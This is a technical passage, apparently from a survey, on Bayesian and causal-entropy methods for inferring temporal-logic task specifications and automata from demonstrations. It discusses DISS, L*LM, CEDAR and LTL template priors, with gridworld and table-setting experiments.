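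The learner doesn't need labels showing which recordings are failures, because each candidate task's rules determine that. For example, the recording of the wet robot is a success under the loose task and a failure under the strict one.

If every recorded robot avoids lava, the task "touch lava" has $p = 0$, and the formula gives it the same log-likelihood as "avoid lava". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore give zero probability to any task at which the expert does worse than random, and treat the remaining tasks as equally likely in advance.

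### Searching 930 candidates

Counting successes is easy, but computing $q$ exactly is a hard counting problem, because the learner has to add up the probabilities of all the random walks that satisfy the task. The search therefore computes $q$ as rarely as possible. If one task implies another, a random robot cannot satisfy the first more often than the second, so among tasks that the same demonstrations satisfy, the most demanding has the highest likelihood.

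The candidates form a lattice ordered by implication, with "never satisfied" at the bottom and "always satisfied" at the top. The search works upwards and counts successes for each candidate. It computes $q$ only if a candidate has more successes than every candidate directly below it. If a candidate directly below has just as many successes, it is at least as likely, so the search can skip the weaker candidate above it.

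In the experiment, the robot already had the rules about recharging and avoiding lava, and a human gave five demonstrations to convey the drying rule. A small grammar over the four tile colours generated 930 candidates for the missing rule, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The search computed $q$ for 172 candidates and took about 95 seconds, roughly 5.5 times faster than brute force. It returned the exact drying rule, which is that whenever the robot is on a recharge tile and has ever been in water, it must have visited a drying tile since it was last in water.

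This is a MAP estimate from a flat prior, and the result depends heavily on the grammar. For example, no short formula expresses the candidate "follow one of the six recorded paths exactly". In a world without slips, ten moves with four options each give about a million paths, so $q$ for this candidate is 6 in $4^{10}$ and its log-likelihood is 72 nats, against 12.3 for the strict task. A learner that allowed every set of histories would always choose this useless answer. Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022), in *Specifications from Demonstrations*, points out the same tendency to overfit and connects the formula to the size principle from concept-learning research, by which an example counts for more under a concept with fewer members.

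### Why the formula fails when the world is random

The factor $p/q$ applies to every successful history, whether good decisions or good luck produced the success. This is harmless in a deterministic world, but in a random one it means the predicted expert can influence chance outcomes, which no real expert can do.

Suppose a robot can choose a safe path, which always succeeds, or a shortcut, which succeeds half the time. A robot choosing at random succeeds with probability $q = 0.75$. Suppose the expert succeeds with probability $p = 0.9$.

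| History | Random robot | Maximum-entropy model | Possible robot with $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe path | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| shortcut, lucky | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| shortcut, unlucky | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

According to the maximum-entropy model, the expert takes the shortcut 40% of the time and succeeds on three quarters of those attempts. This is impossible, because the shortcut succeeds only half the time for any robot. A robot can reach an overall success rate of 90% only by taking the shortcut 20% of the time.

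Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the error comes from moving the transition probabilities into the exponent, which turns each one into a penalty. The predicted agent can then in effect make a fair coin land as it wishes by accepting a penalty of $\ln 2$. In their example, a shortcut leads with equal probability to a goal worth 1 or a state worth −100. With a small enough discount factor, the model predicts that the agent will prefer the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return.

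The error also distorts the evidence. When the learner records one lucky shortcut, the maximum-entropy model makes it 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 times as likely under the task as under random behaviour, which is weak evidence for the task. For the possible robot in the last column, the ratio is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4, which is evidence against the task, because an expert who wanted to succeed would seldom have taken that risk.

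### The causal version

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, repaired this by maximising a different quantity, the causal entropy of the expert's actions:

$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t} \ln \pi(a_t \mid \xi_t)\Big].$$

Here $\xi_t$ is the history up to step $t$, and $\pi(a_t \mid \xi_t)$ is the probability of the next action given that history. Each term depends only on what the expert has already seen, so the predicted expert cannot act on future slips. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole histories equals this causal entropy plus the entropy of the world's transitions. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with uncertain outcomes, and maximising only the causal entropy removes that bias.

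The policy with the highest causal entropy, for a given success rate, follows from a soft Bellman recursion on histories. For an episode of $\tau$ steps,

$$Q(\xi_t, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(\xi_{t+1}) \mid \xi_t, a\big],$$

$$V(\xi_t) = \begin{cases} \alpha\, \varphi(\xi_t) & \text{if } t = \tau \\ \ln \sum_a e^{Q(\xi_t, a)} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

$$\pi(a \mid \xi_t) = e^{Q(\xi_t, a) - V(\xi_t)}.$$

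The learner works backwards from the end of the episode, where a successful history is worth $\alpha$ and a failed one is worth 0. It averages over the environment's possible outcomes using their real probabilities. When the expert chooses an action, the learner takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the available actions' values, which is a soft version of the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation.

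This expert differs slightly from the Boltzmann-rational expert of the earlier sections, whose $Q$-values are computed assuming perfect play after the current step. Here $V$ accounts for later mistakes. An action that leaves many ways to succeed is worth more than one that leaves a single way, because the expert can then choose less carefully and still succeed.

In the shortcut example, the safe path has $Q = \alpha$ and the shortcut has $Q = \alpha/2$, the average of $\alpha$ and 0. The robot takes the shortcut with probability $1/(1 + e^{\alpha/2})$. Setting this to 0.2 gives $\alpha = 2\ln 4 \approx 2.8$ and a success rate of 90%, exactly as in the last column of the table.

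In larger worlds no such formula exists, but the success rate always rises with $\alpha$, so the learner can find $\alpha$ by bisection. It tries a value, runs the recursion, compares the success rate with the target and halves the interval. Fitting $\alpha$ this way also removes the ambiguity between $\alpha$ and the scale of the reward.

### Compressing a billion histories

The recursion runs over histories, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With four moves and two outcomes per move, slip or no slip, a ten-step episode has $8^{10}$ histories, about a billion. The product MDP would avoid this for a single known machine, but the learner has many candidate machines, each with its own memory.

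Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia store the tree of histories as a binary decision diagram, a compressed decision tree whose branches are all yes-or-no. They first write each step as a string of bits. Two bits name one of four moves, and five fair coin flips can represent a slip with probability 1/32. Two rules then shrink the tree:

- if both branches at a point lead to identical subtrees, delete the point;
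- if identical subtrees occur in several places, keep one copy.

Once the robot has touched lava, for example, every continuation fails, so the subtree below that point is replaced by a single "fail". Two histories that reach the same cell at the same time, with the same tiles left to visit, share one subtree.

A choice between two options of equal value $v$ has the soft value $\ln(2e^v) = v + \ln 2$, so the learner adds $\ln 2$ in the recursion for each deleted action bit. A deleted coin flip needs no correction, because the average of two equal values is the same value. With these corrections, one pass over the diagram gives the same policy as the full tree.

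To continue from any point, the learner needs only the robot's cell, the candidate machine's node and the bits of the current step. This limits how many different subtrees can occur at each step. For $b$ coin flips per step and a machine with node set $U$, the number of points in the diagram is at most

$$\tau\,(\log_2|A| + b)\cdot 2^b\,|A|\,|S|\,|U|,$$

which is linear in the episode length $\tau$. For ten steps on an 8 × 8 grid with the five-node machine, this comes to about 2.9 million. The real diagram has only 577 points.

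Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia acknowledge that linear growth isn't surprising, because anyone who knows the machine could run the same recursion on the product MDP with a clock added. They put the resulting table at 2,560 entries per machine node, or 12,800 for five nodes. The diagram's advantage is that constructing it determines what memory is needed without knowing the machine beforehand, and it skips steps that cannot affect whether the task passes or fails.

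### Six demonstrations

In the main experiment, the robot slips left with probability 1/32 and has ten steps to complete the full task. The learner receives six unlabelled demonstrations. Five succeed, but in the sixth the robot keeps slipping left and cannot dry off in time. Because of the slips, the demonstrations that stay out of the water aren't optimal either.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared eight candidates, fitting $\alpha$ for each one to the share of demonstrations that satisfied it. They report log-likelihoods relative to "any behaviour", a task that every history satisfies and under which the robot moves at random.

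| Candidate | Relative log-likelihood (nats) | Points in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| recharge, avoid lava, don't recharge while wet (true task) | 27 | 577 |
| recharge, don't recharge while wet | 15 | 1,842 |
| recharge | 5 | 1,628 |
| recharge, avoid lava | 4 | 523 |
| any behaviour | 0 | 1 |
| avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | −2 | 1,913 |
| don't recharge while wet | −10 | 850 |
| avoid lava | −22 | 1,797 |

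Under a uniform prior, these figures give the true task a posterior probability of 0.999994 and the runner-up, which omits lava, 0.000006. The other six tasks have a combined probability of less than one in a billion.

Overturning this result would take prior odds of more than $e^{12}$, or about 160,000 to 1, in favour of the runner-up. The published scores are whole numbers, so the exact threshold lies between 60,000 and 440,000 to 1. If the prior halves with every extra bit of description, the lava clause would have to add more than 17 bits. The prior odds in the junction example, 20 to 1, are far below this threshold.

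However, much of this certainty comes from the list of candidates. The eight candidates are all the combinations of three clauses, and the true task consists of those three clauses. The posterior therefore shows which clauses to include, assuming these are the right ones to consider. If we added another task to the list, such as one with a slightly different drying rule that the six demonstrations don't distinguish from the true one, it could take up to half the probability under the same flat prior.

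How much a clause changes the score also depends on the other clauses. Adding "avoid lava" to the runner-up raises the score by 12 nats, but adding it to "recharge" alone lowers the score by 1, and adding it to "any behaviour" lowers it by 22. A learner therefore cannot test each clause separately and keep the ones that help. Starting from "any behaviour" and always adding the most helpful clause would have worked here, with the score rising to 5, then 15, then 27.

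### One failed demonstration

The causal and non-causal models differ most clearly when the only demonstration is a failure. In this test, a robot attempts the full task, but wind pushes it off course and the recording never shows it finishing. Episodes last 15 steps, and the slip probability is again 1/32. Estimating the success rate from one failure would give zero, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia set it to 0.9 for every candidate.

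The causal model gave the true task more than three times the likelihood of "avoid lava", "recharge" or "any behaviour". That is a difference of only a little over one nat, but it comes from a recording in which the task never succeeds. The model could still favour the true task because the robot's moves after each gust reveal what it was trying to do.

The non-causal model put the true task last. Its scores relative to "any behaviour" were −2.83 for "avoid lava", −3.16 for "recharge" and −3.17 for the true task. (With $p = 0.9$, the formula cannot go below $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$, so these are probably base-2 logarithms. The ranking is the same in either base.)

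The ranking follows from the failure factor $(1-p)/(1-q)$. With $p$ fixed, this factor is smallest when $q$ is smallest, so a failure counts most heavily against the most demanding task. The factor does not depend on how the robot failed. A robot that fails after fighting the wind for the whole episode gets the same factor as one that fails after wandering off.

### One fitted coefficient per candidate

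This method refits $\alpha$ for each candidate and then treats the fitted value as if it were known. Averaging over $\alpha$, as in the junction example, can give noticeably different odds.

In the six recordings with one wet robot, for example, the strict task led by 14 to 1 when $p$ was refitted for each task. If the learner instead treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely and averages over them, the lead grows to 36 to 1. Refitting favours the loose task because a rate of exactly 1 fits six successes out of six better than almost any rate chosen in advance.

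In the causal model, the robot moves at random when $\alpha = 0$, whatever the task, so every candidate scores exactly 0. After refitting, "avoid lava" scores −22, which means that the fitted coefficient explains the demonstrations far worse than $\alpha = 0$ would. This can happen because the fit matches the success rate instead of maximising the likelihood, which is a different goal in a random world with few demonstrations. The recorded robots nearly always avoid lava, so the fit probably produces an extremely cautious robot whose only goal is to avoid lava. Such a robot would never walk close to lava on its way to a recharge tile.

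Averaging over $\alpha$ would remove the extreme negative scores. If the prior on $\alpha$ put 10% of its weight at zero, "avoid lava" would score at least $\ln 0.1$, or −2.3. The leading candidates' scores might also change, since another $\alpha$ could give either of them a higher score than the fitted value does. The true task's 12-nat lead is between two fitted experts, and it could be larger or smaller between two averaged ones.

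Vazquez-Chanlatte describes two ways to choose the success rate. The learner can estimate it from the data when there are many demonstrations, but the user has to set it by hand when there are only a few, as in the test with the single failed demonstration.

### The missing prior

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia look for a MAP estimate but leave open how to choose the candidates and how to set the prior. They consider a good prior essential for avoiding overfitting and for learning from only one or two demonstrations. They also warn that a prior can make the search much harder, because it can outweigh the structure in the likelihood that would otherwise guide the learner.

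On the strict task, the candidate that memorises the recordings led by 60 nats, or 87 bits. A prior based on description length more than cancels this lead. Writing out six paths of ten moves takes 120 bits, whereas picking one rule from a list of 930 takes about 10, so the prior favours the rule by about 110 bits.

Randomness in the environment also helps a little, even without a prior. Vazquez-Chanlatte explains that when fewer histories count as success, the expert's moves look necessary but also risky, because the expert has fewer ways to recover after a slip. If only the recorded paths count as success, a single gust of wind can make the expert fail.

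In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) took up both open questions. A task's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its description, and the demonstrations guide the search for new candidates, so no fixed list is needed. They kept the decision-diagram planner and tested the method on a similar grid with one or two demonstrations. With so little data, they fixed $\alpha$ at 10 for every candidate instead of estimating a success rate. Fitting $\alpha$ to bring the success rate as close as possible to 4/5 gave nearly identical results.

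## Searching the space of automata from a few demonstrations

Computing the causal-entropy likelihood requires a separate planning run for each task. That was manageable for eight candidates, but there are far more automata. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a reward machine for pass-or-fail tasks, in which an episode passes if it ends in an accepting node. With four nodes and four tile colours, there are $4^{16} \times 2^4$, or about 69 billion, ways to fill in the transition table and choose the accepting nodes. Vazquez-Chanlatte's planner took 4 to 10 seconds per automaton. Even if only one in ten of these is a distinct task, scoring them all would take more than 800 years, and the learner doesn't know in advance that four nodes are enough.

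Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues first posted in 2021, uses the demonstrations to decide which automaton to try next. It repeats three steps:

1. An automaton learner proposes a small DFA that agrees with a set of example histories, each labelled "pass" or "fail". The set starts empty.
2. A planner predicts how an expert would pursue that task, and the search looks for a history whose label, if flipped, would make the demonstrations less surprising.
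3. The search adds the flipped label to the examples, or backtracks if the candidates are getting worse.

### From surprising moves to guessed labels

The surprise of the demonstrations under a candidate task $\varphi$ is their negative log-likelihood, $h(\varphi) = -\sum_i \ln P(\xi_i \mid \varphi)$. Suppose a robot slips into water, visits a drying tile and then recharges, while the current candidate requires only recharging and avoiding lava. The trip to the drying tile is surprising because the robot could have recharged directly. It would be less surprising if the direct route failed the task, so DISS tentatively labels "water, recharge" as a failing history.

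To find such histories automatically, DISS examines every point $k$ at which the robot could have left the recorded path. Let $V_k$ be the combined soft value of all the ways to leave there. An automaton has no gradient, but the surprise is a smooth function of these values, with slope

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial V_k} = \sum_{(i,j)} n_{ij}\,(p_{ik} - p_{jk}).$$

The sum is over the expert's recorded moves from a point $i$ to a point $j$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times each move occurs in the demonstrations. The term $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the predicted expert, starting at $i$, follows the recordings as far as $k$ and then departs from them.

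For example, suppose the predicted expert leaves the water for the recharge tile with probability 0.8 and for the drying tile with probability 0.2. From the drying tile it continues as recorded with probability 0.9. The slope for leaving the path in the water is then 0.8. The slope for leaving it at the drying tile is 0.02, the sum of $0.2 \times 0.1 - 0.1 = -0.08$ from the move into that tile and 0.1 from the move out of it. The first slope is 40 times the second, so DISS concentrates on the shortcut from the water.

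A positive slope means that the surprise would fall if the alternatives were worth less, so DISS relabels a currently passing path as "fail". If the slope is negative, it relabels a failing path as "pass". Negative slopes can arise at chance events, such as when the expert walks where a gust could push it off course. The move is less surprising if some path after the gust counts as a success. DISS picks the point of departure at random, favoring steep slopes, and then draws a likely continuation from the planner.

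The slopes are misleading when two actions have the same effect, such as walking into either wall in a corner. The alternative to the recorded move then leads to the same result as the recorded move, and DISS may label a successful demonstration "fail". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest treating all actions as equivalent at first and separating two of them only when some candidate task gives them different values.

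### Proposing and dropping candidates

The automaton learner uses a SAT solver, a program that finds solutions to logical constraints. It lists the first 20 DFAs that agree with the labels, roughly from smallest to largest, and draws one with a probability that falls exponentially with its size. If the labels include "water, drying tile, recharge" as a pass and "water, recharge" as a fail, they already rule out the task that ignores drying.

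DISS then computes the candidate's energy,

$$U(\varphi) = h(\varphi) + c \cdot \text{size}(\varphi),$$

where the size is the length of the automaton's description in bits and $c$ is a weight. If the energy is lower than before, DISS keeps the new candidate and its labels. If it is higher by $\Delta U$, DISS keeps them with probability $e^{-\Delta U/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls from about 100 to 1 over 100 iterations. Every ten iterations it returns to the labels behind one of the best candidates so far. This is a form of simulated annealing, which can also search over machines with numeric rewards. In the 2022 version, Vazquez-Chanlatte resets every 30 iterations and also drops labels at random, so that a wrong guess does not constrain the search for long.

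### Automaton size as a prior

Minimising the energy is the same as maximising a posterior whose prior is proportional to $e^{-c \cdot \text{size}}$, so the weight $c$ determines how much evidence an extra rule needs. The 2021 experiments used $c = 1$, so a rule that adds 10 bits has to reduce the surprise by 10 nats. The 2022 version used $c = 1/50$, so the same rule has to reduce it by only 0.2 nats. Vazquez-Chanlatte chose this value to express a belief that the task takes not much more than 50 nats to describe. The true automaton takes about 40 nats.

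With $c = 1$ the prior is well defined. At most $2^s$ automata have a description of $s$ bits, each with weight $e^{-s}$, so the weights sum to less than 4. With $c = 1/50$ each extra bit lowers the weight by only 2%, while the number of automata grows much faster, so the total is infinite. The total stays infinite after conditioning on demonstrations, because infinitely many large automata behave identically in a 15-step episode and so have the same likelihood. A lowest-energy automaton still exists, since the surprise cannot fall below zero, but a posterior over all automata exists only if the learner sets a maximum size. Vazquez-Chanlatte describes the prior as a geometric distribution over sizes. That would be a proper prior if the learner divided each size's probability among the automata of that size, but the energy omits this division.

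### Competence when demonstrations are few

Because there are too few demonstrations to estimate a success rate, DISS fixes $\alpha$ at 10, which assumes a competent expert. A single detour therefore counts as evidence, because such an expert would not have made it without a reason. The assumption also lets DISS learn from an unfinished recording, since every move is informative even if the episode has not yet succeeded.

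A fixed $\alpha$ also limits overfitting. In a world without slips, a demonstration is at most $e^{\alpha}$ times as likely under any task as under random behaviour. With $\alpha = 10$, one recording therefore gives at most 10 nats of evidence for a task over random behaviour, even for a task that encodes the exact recorded path. Assuming that the expert is competent does harm if the expert is careless, as in the junction example.

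### Tests with one and two demonstrations

The tests reuse the recharging world, but the wind now pushes the robot down. In one demonstration, the robot goes straight to a recharge tile. In the other, it slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a recharge tile.

In the harder test, DISS received both demonstrations and could consider any DFA over the four colours. In the easier test, it received only the second demonstration, cut off before the end, along with the rules about recharging and lava. In both tests the learner ignored plain tiles and merged repeats of the same colour. One baseline enumerated DFAs by size, and another ran DISS but chose the points of departure uniformly at random.

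| | Any DFA allowed | Recharging and lava rules known |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2, complete | 1, incomplete |
| DISS iterations to its lowest energy (2022) | 10–30 | 1–2 |
| DFAs in the enumeration baseline (2022) | 80 | 40 |
| Run time of DISS (2021) | 542 s | 353 s |
| Run time with random departures (2021) | 764 s | 464 s |
| Run time of enumeration (2021) | 617 s | 820 s |

The iteration counts are for searches with a strong preference for steep slopes, and each is based on medians of five runs. In the easier test, enumeration needed 13 candidates to match what DISS found in one or two. The gains in run time are smaller, at 12% over enumeration in the harder test. Planning takes most of the time in either case. The times are for whole runs, not just the time to reach a solution.

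In both tests DISS learned that a wet robot must dry off before recharging, and in the harder one it also learned that touching lava means permanent failure. The best automata still accepted different histories from the true task once the robot had visited a certain colour. In this grid, a robot that reached one tile of that colour could do little else within the 15 steps, so many of these automata had exactly the same energy. More demonstrations in the same grid or a better search would not separate them.

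A different prior can improve the result. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a task as several small DFAs that must all accept, which allows independent rules to be described briefly. For instance, a task with two separate ordering rules needs nine nodes as a single DFA, but splits into two much smaller ones. With the same two demonstrations, the paper's version of DISS recovered the recharging task exactly, using fewer than 60 guessed labels and taking about as long as the original. Since the demonstrations were the same, the improvement came from the prior, which happened to suit this task.

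The choice of demonstrations also matters. An expert who avoids the water gives no direct evidence about drying. In five gridworld tasks, Vazquez-Chanlatte compared ordinary expert demonstrations with pairs of demonstrations chosen to be surprising under rival tasks. The ordinary ones showed which colours the robot must always visit or avoid, but gave little evidence about conditional rules. The chosen pairs often included a slip that triggered such a rule, followed by the expert's response.

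### A best guess and a shortlist

DISS does not sample from the posterior, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write as proportional to $e^{-U}$, although they describe DISS as providing a belief over tasks. How often it visits an automaton therefore does not estimate that automaton's probability. A valid sampler would have to correct for proposals that favour some automata over others, and keep the temperature at 1. Halfway through a run of 100 iterations, the temperature in DISS is 51, and a candidate that is worse by 10 nats has an 82% chance of acceptance, compared with about 1 in 22,000 at temperature 1. The resets distort the visit frequencies further by returning to the best candidates.

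The algorithm returns every automaton it has visited, and the one with the lowest energy is an approximate MAP estimate. A learner can also weight the distinct automata by $e^{-U}$. The odds between any two of them are then correct under the model, but their absolute probabilities are too high because every unvisited automaton gets probability zero. If ten automata tie for the lowest energy and DISS finds only one, that one could appear nearly certain when its real probability is at most 10%. Vazquez-Chanlatte does something similar when generating demonstrations for teaching, replacing a sum over all tasks with a sum over a few of the best tasks DISS has found.

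### Answers from a language model

Evidence besides demonstrations can shorten the search. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model a written description of the task and asked it whether particular colour sequences were allowed. In each DISS iteration, the automaton learner finds the two smallest DFAs that agree with the labels so far and asks the model about a sequence on which they disagree. A "yes" or "no" eliminates one of the two, and "unsure" eliminates neither.

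They tested this on the recharging task with a similar pair of demonstrations, the model Mixtral-8x7B and up to 32 questions per iteration. Without any questions, the search ran out of iterations before it reached the energy of the true automaton. This suggests that the low energies DISS reached quickly in the earlier tests were not always the lowest possible. The final energy tended to fall with more questions. Many runs found exactly the right automaton, and others found variants that were hard to distinguish from it based on the demonstrations and the grid.

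The search still needed the demonstrations even when the description contained all three rules, and it took 5 to 15 iterations of labels guessed from them. Leaving the drying rule out of the description made the results only slightly worse, because the demonstrations supplied the missing information. Allowing "unsure" as an answer also helped, since without it the model often made up an answer after reasoning that the answer was unknown. The classic automaton-learning algorithm L\* did worse than the SAT-based learner because it makes many queries that matter little to the task, and each is another chance for a false answer.

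L\*LM uses the answers to choose candidates, but its energy contains only the surprise and the size. A Bayesian learner would add a term for the answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, one answer shifts the log odds between two automata that disagree about the sequence by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ nats. L\*LM treats each answer as certain, so a single mistake can exclude the true automaton from a round. It also stores the answers, so repeating a question can't correct the mistake.

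More recent work deals with such persistent errors by testing the learned automata. *CEDAR*, by Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026), learns DFAs for tasks in the video game Minecraft from a language model's answers, without expert demonstrations. An agent then acts on the learned automaton. If the automaton accepts a run that did not achieve the goal, the learner uses that run as a counterexample to revise the automaton. The underlying algorithm, from *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (2026), can recover the correct automaton despite persistently wrong answers, provided the counterexamples are valid.

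In one test the agent had to collect diamonds but sleep at night. CEDAR found a diamond and obeyed the rule in all five trials, while four versions of agents that write their own code never did both in the same trial. With only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for CEDAR's success rate extends down to 48%. CEDAR also needs to observe whether a run achieved its goal, which a learner with only an expert's recordings cannot do. It assigns no probabilities to alternative automata.

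## Strong prior structure: formula templates and machines with blank rewards

DISS considers every automaton and uses a size prior to favor simple ones. A learner can avoid most of that search by fixing much of the task's structure in advance. One way is to assume that every task is a list of rules of three kinds and infer which rules are on the list. Another is to have a human designer specify the machine's states and transitions, so that the learner infers only the reward for each transition.

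### From a formula to an automaton

Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Chou and colleagues also used, combine event labels with operators that refer to time. $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step, $\mathbf{F}\,p$ that it holds at some step, and $q\,\mathbf{U}\,p$ that $p$ holds at some step and $q$ holds at every step before it. Every history either satisfies a formula or violates it, so a formula is a task specification.

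Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, convert a formula into an automaton by tracking what the agent still has to do. Each node stands for the formula that the rest of the history must satisfy. Take

$$\mathbf{F}\,\text{office} \wedge (\neg\text{office}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{coffee}),$$

which means "visit the office, but not before getting coffee". The label "none" changes nothing. After "coffee", only $\mathbf{F}\,\text{office}$ remains, and the next "office" completes the task. If "office" comes first, the second clause can no longer come true, and the automaton enters a failed node that it never leaves. That makes four nodes in total.

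This task is stricter than the coffee machine, which ignores an early visit to the office and lets the agent go back for coffee.

### Three kinds of rule

Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), consider only formulas of the form

$$\varphi = \bigwedge_{\tau \in T} \mathbf{G}\,\tau \;\wedge \bigwedge_{w \in W_1} (\eta_w \to \mathbf{F}\,\omega_w) \;\wedge \bigwedge_{(v,w) \in W_2} \big(\eta_v \to (\neg\omega_w\,\mathbf{U}\,\omega_v)\big).$$

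Their main test is setting a dinner table, which has a rule of each kind:

- $\mathbf{G}\,\tau$ is a condition that always holds. The person's wrists must never come too close to a centrepiece.
- $\eta_w \to \mathbf{F}\,\omega_w$ is a subtask to complete. If the meal calls for a fork ($\eta_w$), the fork must end up in its place ($\omega_w$).
- $\neg\omega_w\,\mathbf{U}\,\omega_v$ is an ordering constraint. The small plate must not go down until the large plate has.

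The learner knows the labels, the candidate conditions and subtasks, and which subtasks each episode requires. It has to infer the sets $T$, $W_1$ and $W_2$. With eight pieces of tableware and one centrepiece, there are $2^9 = 512$ ways to choose $T$ and $W_1$, and each choice can be combined with any ordering.

The prior includes each candidate condition and each subtask with probability 0.8, so unlike a size prior it favors longer formulas. Shah and colleagues wrote three alternative priors over the orderings as small random programs. The first shuffles the subtasks into a single chain. The "separate chains" program also shuffles them, but after each subtask it starts a new chain with probability 0.3, and subtasks in different chains can happen in any order. The "forest" program builds trees in which each subtask must precede everything below it, but subtasks on separate branches can happen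 in any order.

These choices rule out many orderings. The table shows how many different orderings each prior allows and how many consistent sets of ordering constraints there are in total.

| Prior | Orderings of 3 subtasks | Orderings of 8 subtasks | A rule it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| single chain | 6 | 40,320 | fork and spoon in either order |
| separate chains | 13 | 394,353 | plate first, then fork and spoon in either order |
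| forest | 16 | 4,782,969 | fork and spoon in either order, then plate |
| no restriction | 19 | 431,723,379 | – |

For eight subtasks, even the forest prior excludes about 99% of the possible orderings. That is acceptable if real tasks rarely have a step with two independent prerequisites, but assembly tasks often do, since two parts may both have to be ready before someone can join them.

### The restrictiveness likelihood

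The 2018 model does not use the expert's actions or the world's transition probabilities, and it never plans. Its likelihood depends only on the number of clauses $N(\varphi)$ in the formula:

$$P(\xi \mid \varphi) \propto \begin{cases} 2^{N(\varphi)} & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \epsilon & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If all $2^N$ true-or-false combinations of $N$ clauses were equally likely, a history would satisfy every clause by chance with probability $2^{-N}$. A satisfied formula therefore deserves more credit the more clauses it has. Each clause adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats per demonstration that satisfies the formula.

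This is the size principle again, with $2^{-N}$ in place of the random robot's success rate $q$ from the recharging task. Computing $2^{-N}$ takes almost no work, unlike computing $q$.

The replacement is rough because clauses are not independent. The model counts every pair of subtasks in a chain as a separate clause, so a chain of eight has 28 ordering clauses, which raise the log-likelihood by 19.4 nats per demonstration. But a random ordering of eight subtasks matches the chain with probability 1/40,320, which justifies an increase of only 10.6 nats. The likelihood therefore favours long chains more strongly than the data warrant.

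It also cannot distinguish a rule from a habit. Suppose the forks are nearest to the person, who always places them first to save walking. After ten demonstrations, the odds in favour of a "forks first" rule have risen by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. A likelihood based on planning would give little or no evidence for the rule, because the layout already explains the order.

Shah and colleagues set the penalty $\epsilon$ so that one demonstration that fails a formula should cancel four that satisfy it. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) later added demonstrations that a teacher has marked as unacceptable, in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. If a formula with $N$ clauses correctly rejects such a demonstration, its likelihood is proportional to $2^N/(2^N - 1)$. This factor is 2 for one clause but only 1.0002 for twelve, because nearly every random history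 fails at least one of twelve clauses. The learner therefore benefits from unacceptable demonstrations mainly by eliminating formulas that accept them.

The learner samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The sampler proposes random moves from one formula to another, and accepts or rejects each move so that in the long run it visits every formula in proportion to its posterior probability. Unlike in DISS, the visit counts therefore estimate the posterior if the run is long enough. Shah and colleagues drew 10,000 samples and discarded the first 100.

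### Waypoints and dinner tables

In the synthetic tests, an agent moves around a plane with five threats to avoid and four or five points to visit. The threats change position in every demonstration.

When the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order, the restrictiveness likelihood did better than a simpler one that gives every satisfied formula the same score. With the simpler likelihood, the posterior favoured short formulas that were true of every demonstration but left out much of the task. The restrictiveness likelihood also narrowed the posterior to fewer formulas as demonstrations accumulated.

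Shah and colleagues found that when three of five points had a fixed order, the true formula was among the five most probable after ten or more demonstrations, under both the separate-chains and the forest prior. When the points had no order, ten demonstrations made the true formula the MAP estimate under both priors. Four points in a fixed order seem like an easy case, but with the forest prior the learner did not recover the full order even from 30 demonstrations, although that prior allows it. The learner recovered it with the separate-chains prior.

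Inference took about 10 minutes for five demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50. A competing method that searches formulas from short to long took 33 minutes with three clauses and found none of the relevant rules. With five clauses, it had not finished after 24 hours.

In the dinner-table task, six people gave 71 demonstrations while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and the tableware. The true formula has twelve clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces, and three for the order of large plate, small plate and bowl. With the separate-chains prior, the true formula was among the five most probable for every size of training set.

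The forest prior added orderings that the task does not require. With all 71 demonstrations, its MAP estimate also required the fork to go down before the spoon, which was true of all but four demonstrations. Under the intended penalty, this formula should have scored clearly lower than the one without that ordering, because four failures cancel 16 of its 67 successes and one extra clause cannot make up the difference. Either the penalty was weaker than Shah and colleagues intended, or the sampler had not found the better formula.

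The reported accuracy is the number of clauses that the inferred and true formulas share, divided by the number of clauses in either, and it is over 90% in both domains. A formula that lacks one of the twelve clauses still scores 92%, even if leaving out that clause is a serious error.

### Planning against the whole posterior

The planning paper uses the table-setting posterior to measure what such an error costs. Its input is a set of formulas with probabilities, and it compares several ways of acting on them. The "most likely" plan satisfies the MAP estimate and ignores the rest. The "minimum regret" plan maximises

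$$\sum_{\varphi} P(\varphi)\, r_\varphi(\xi),$$

where $r_\varphi(\xi)$ is 1 if the history satisfies $\varphi$ and −1 if it does not.

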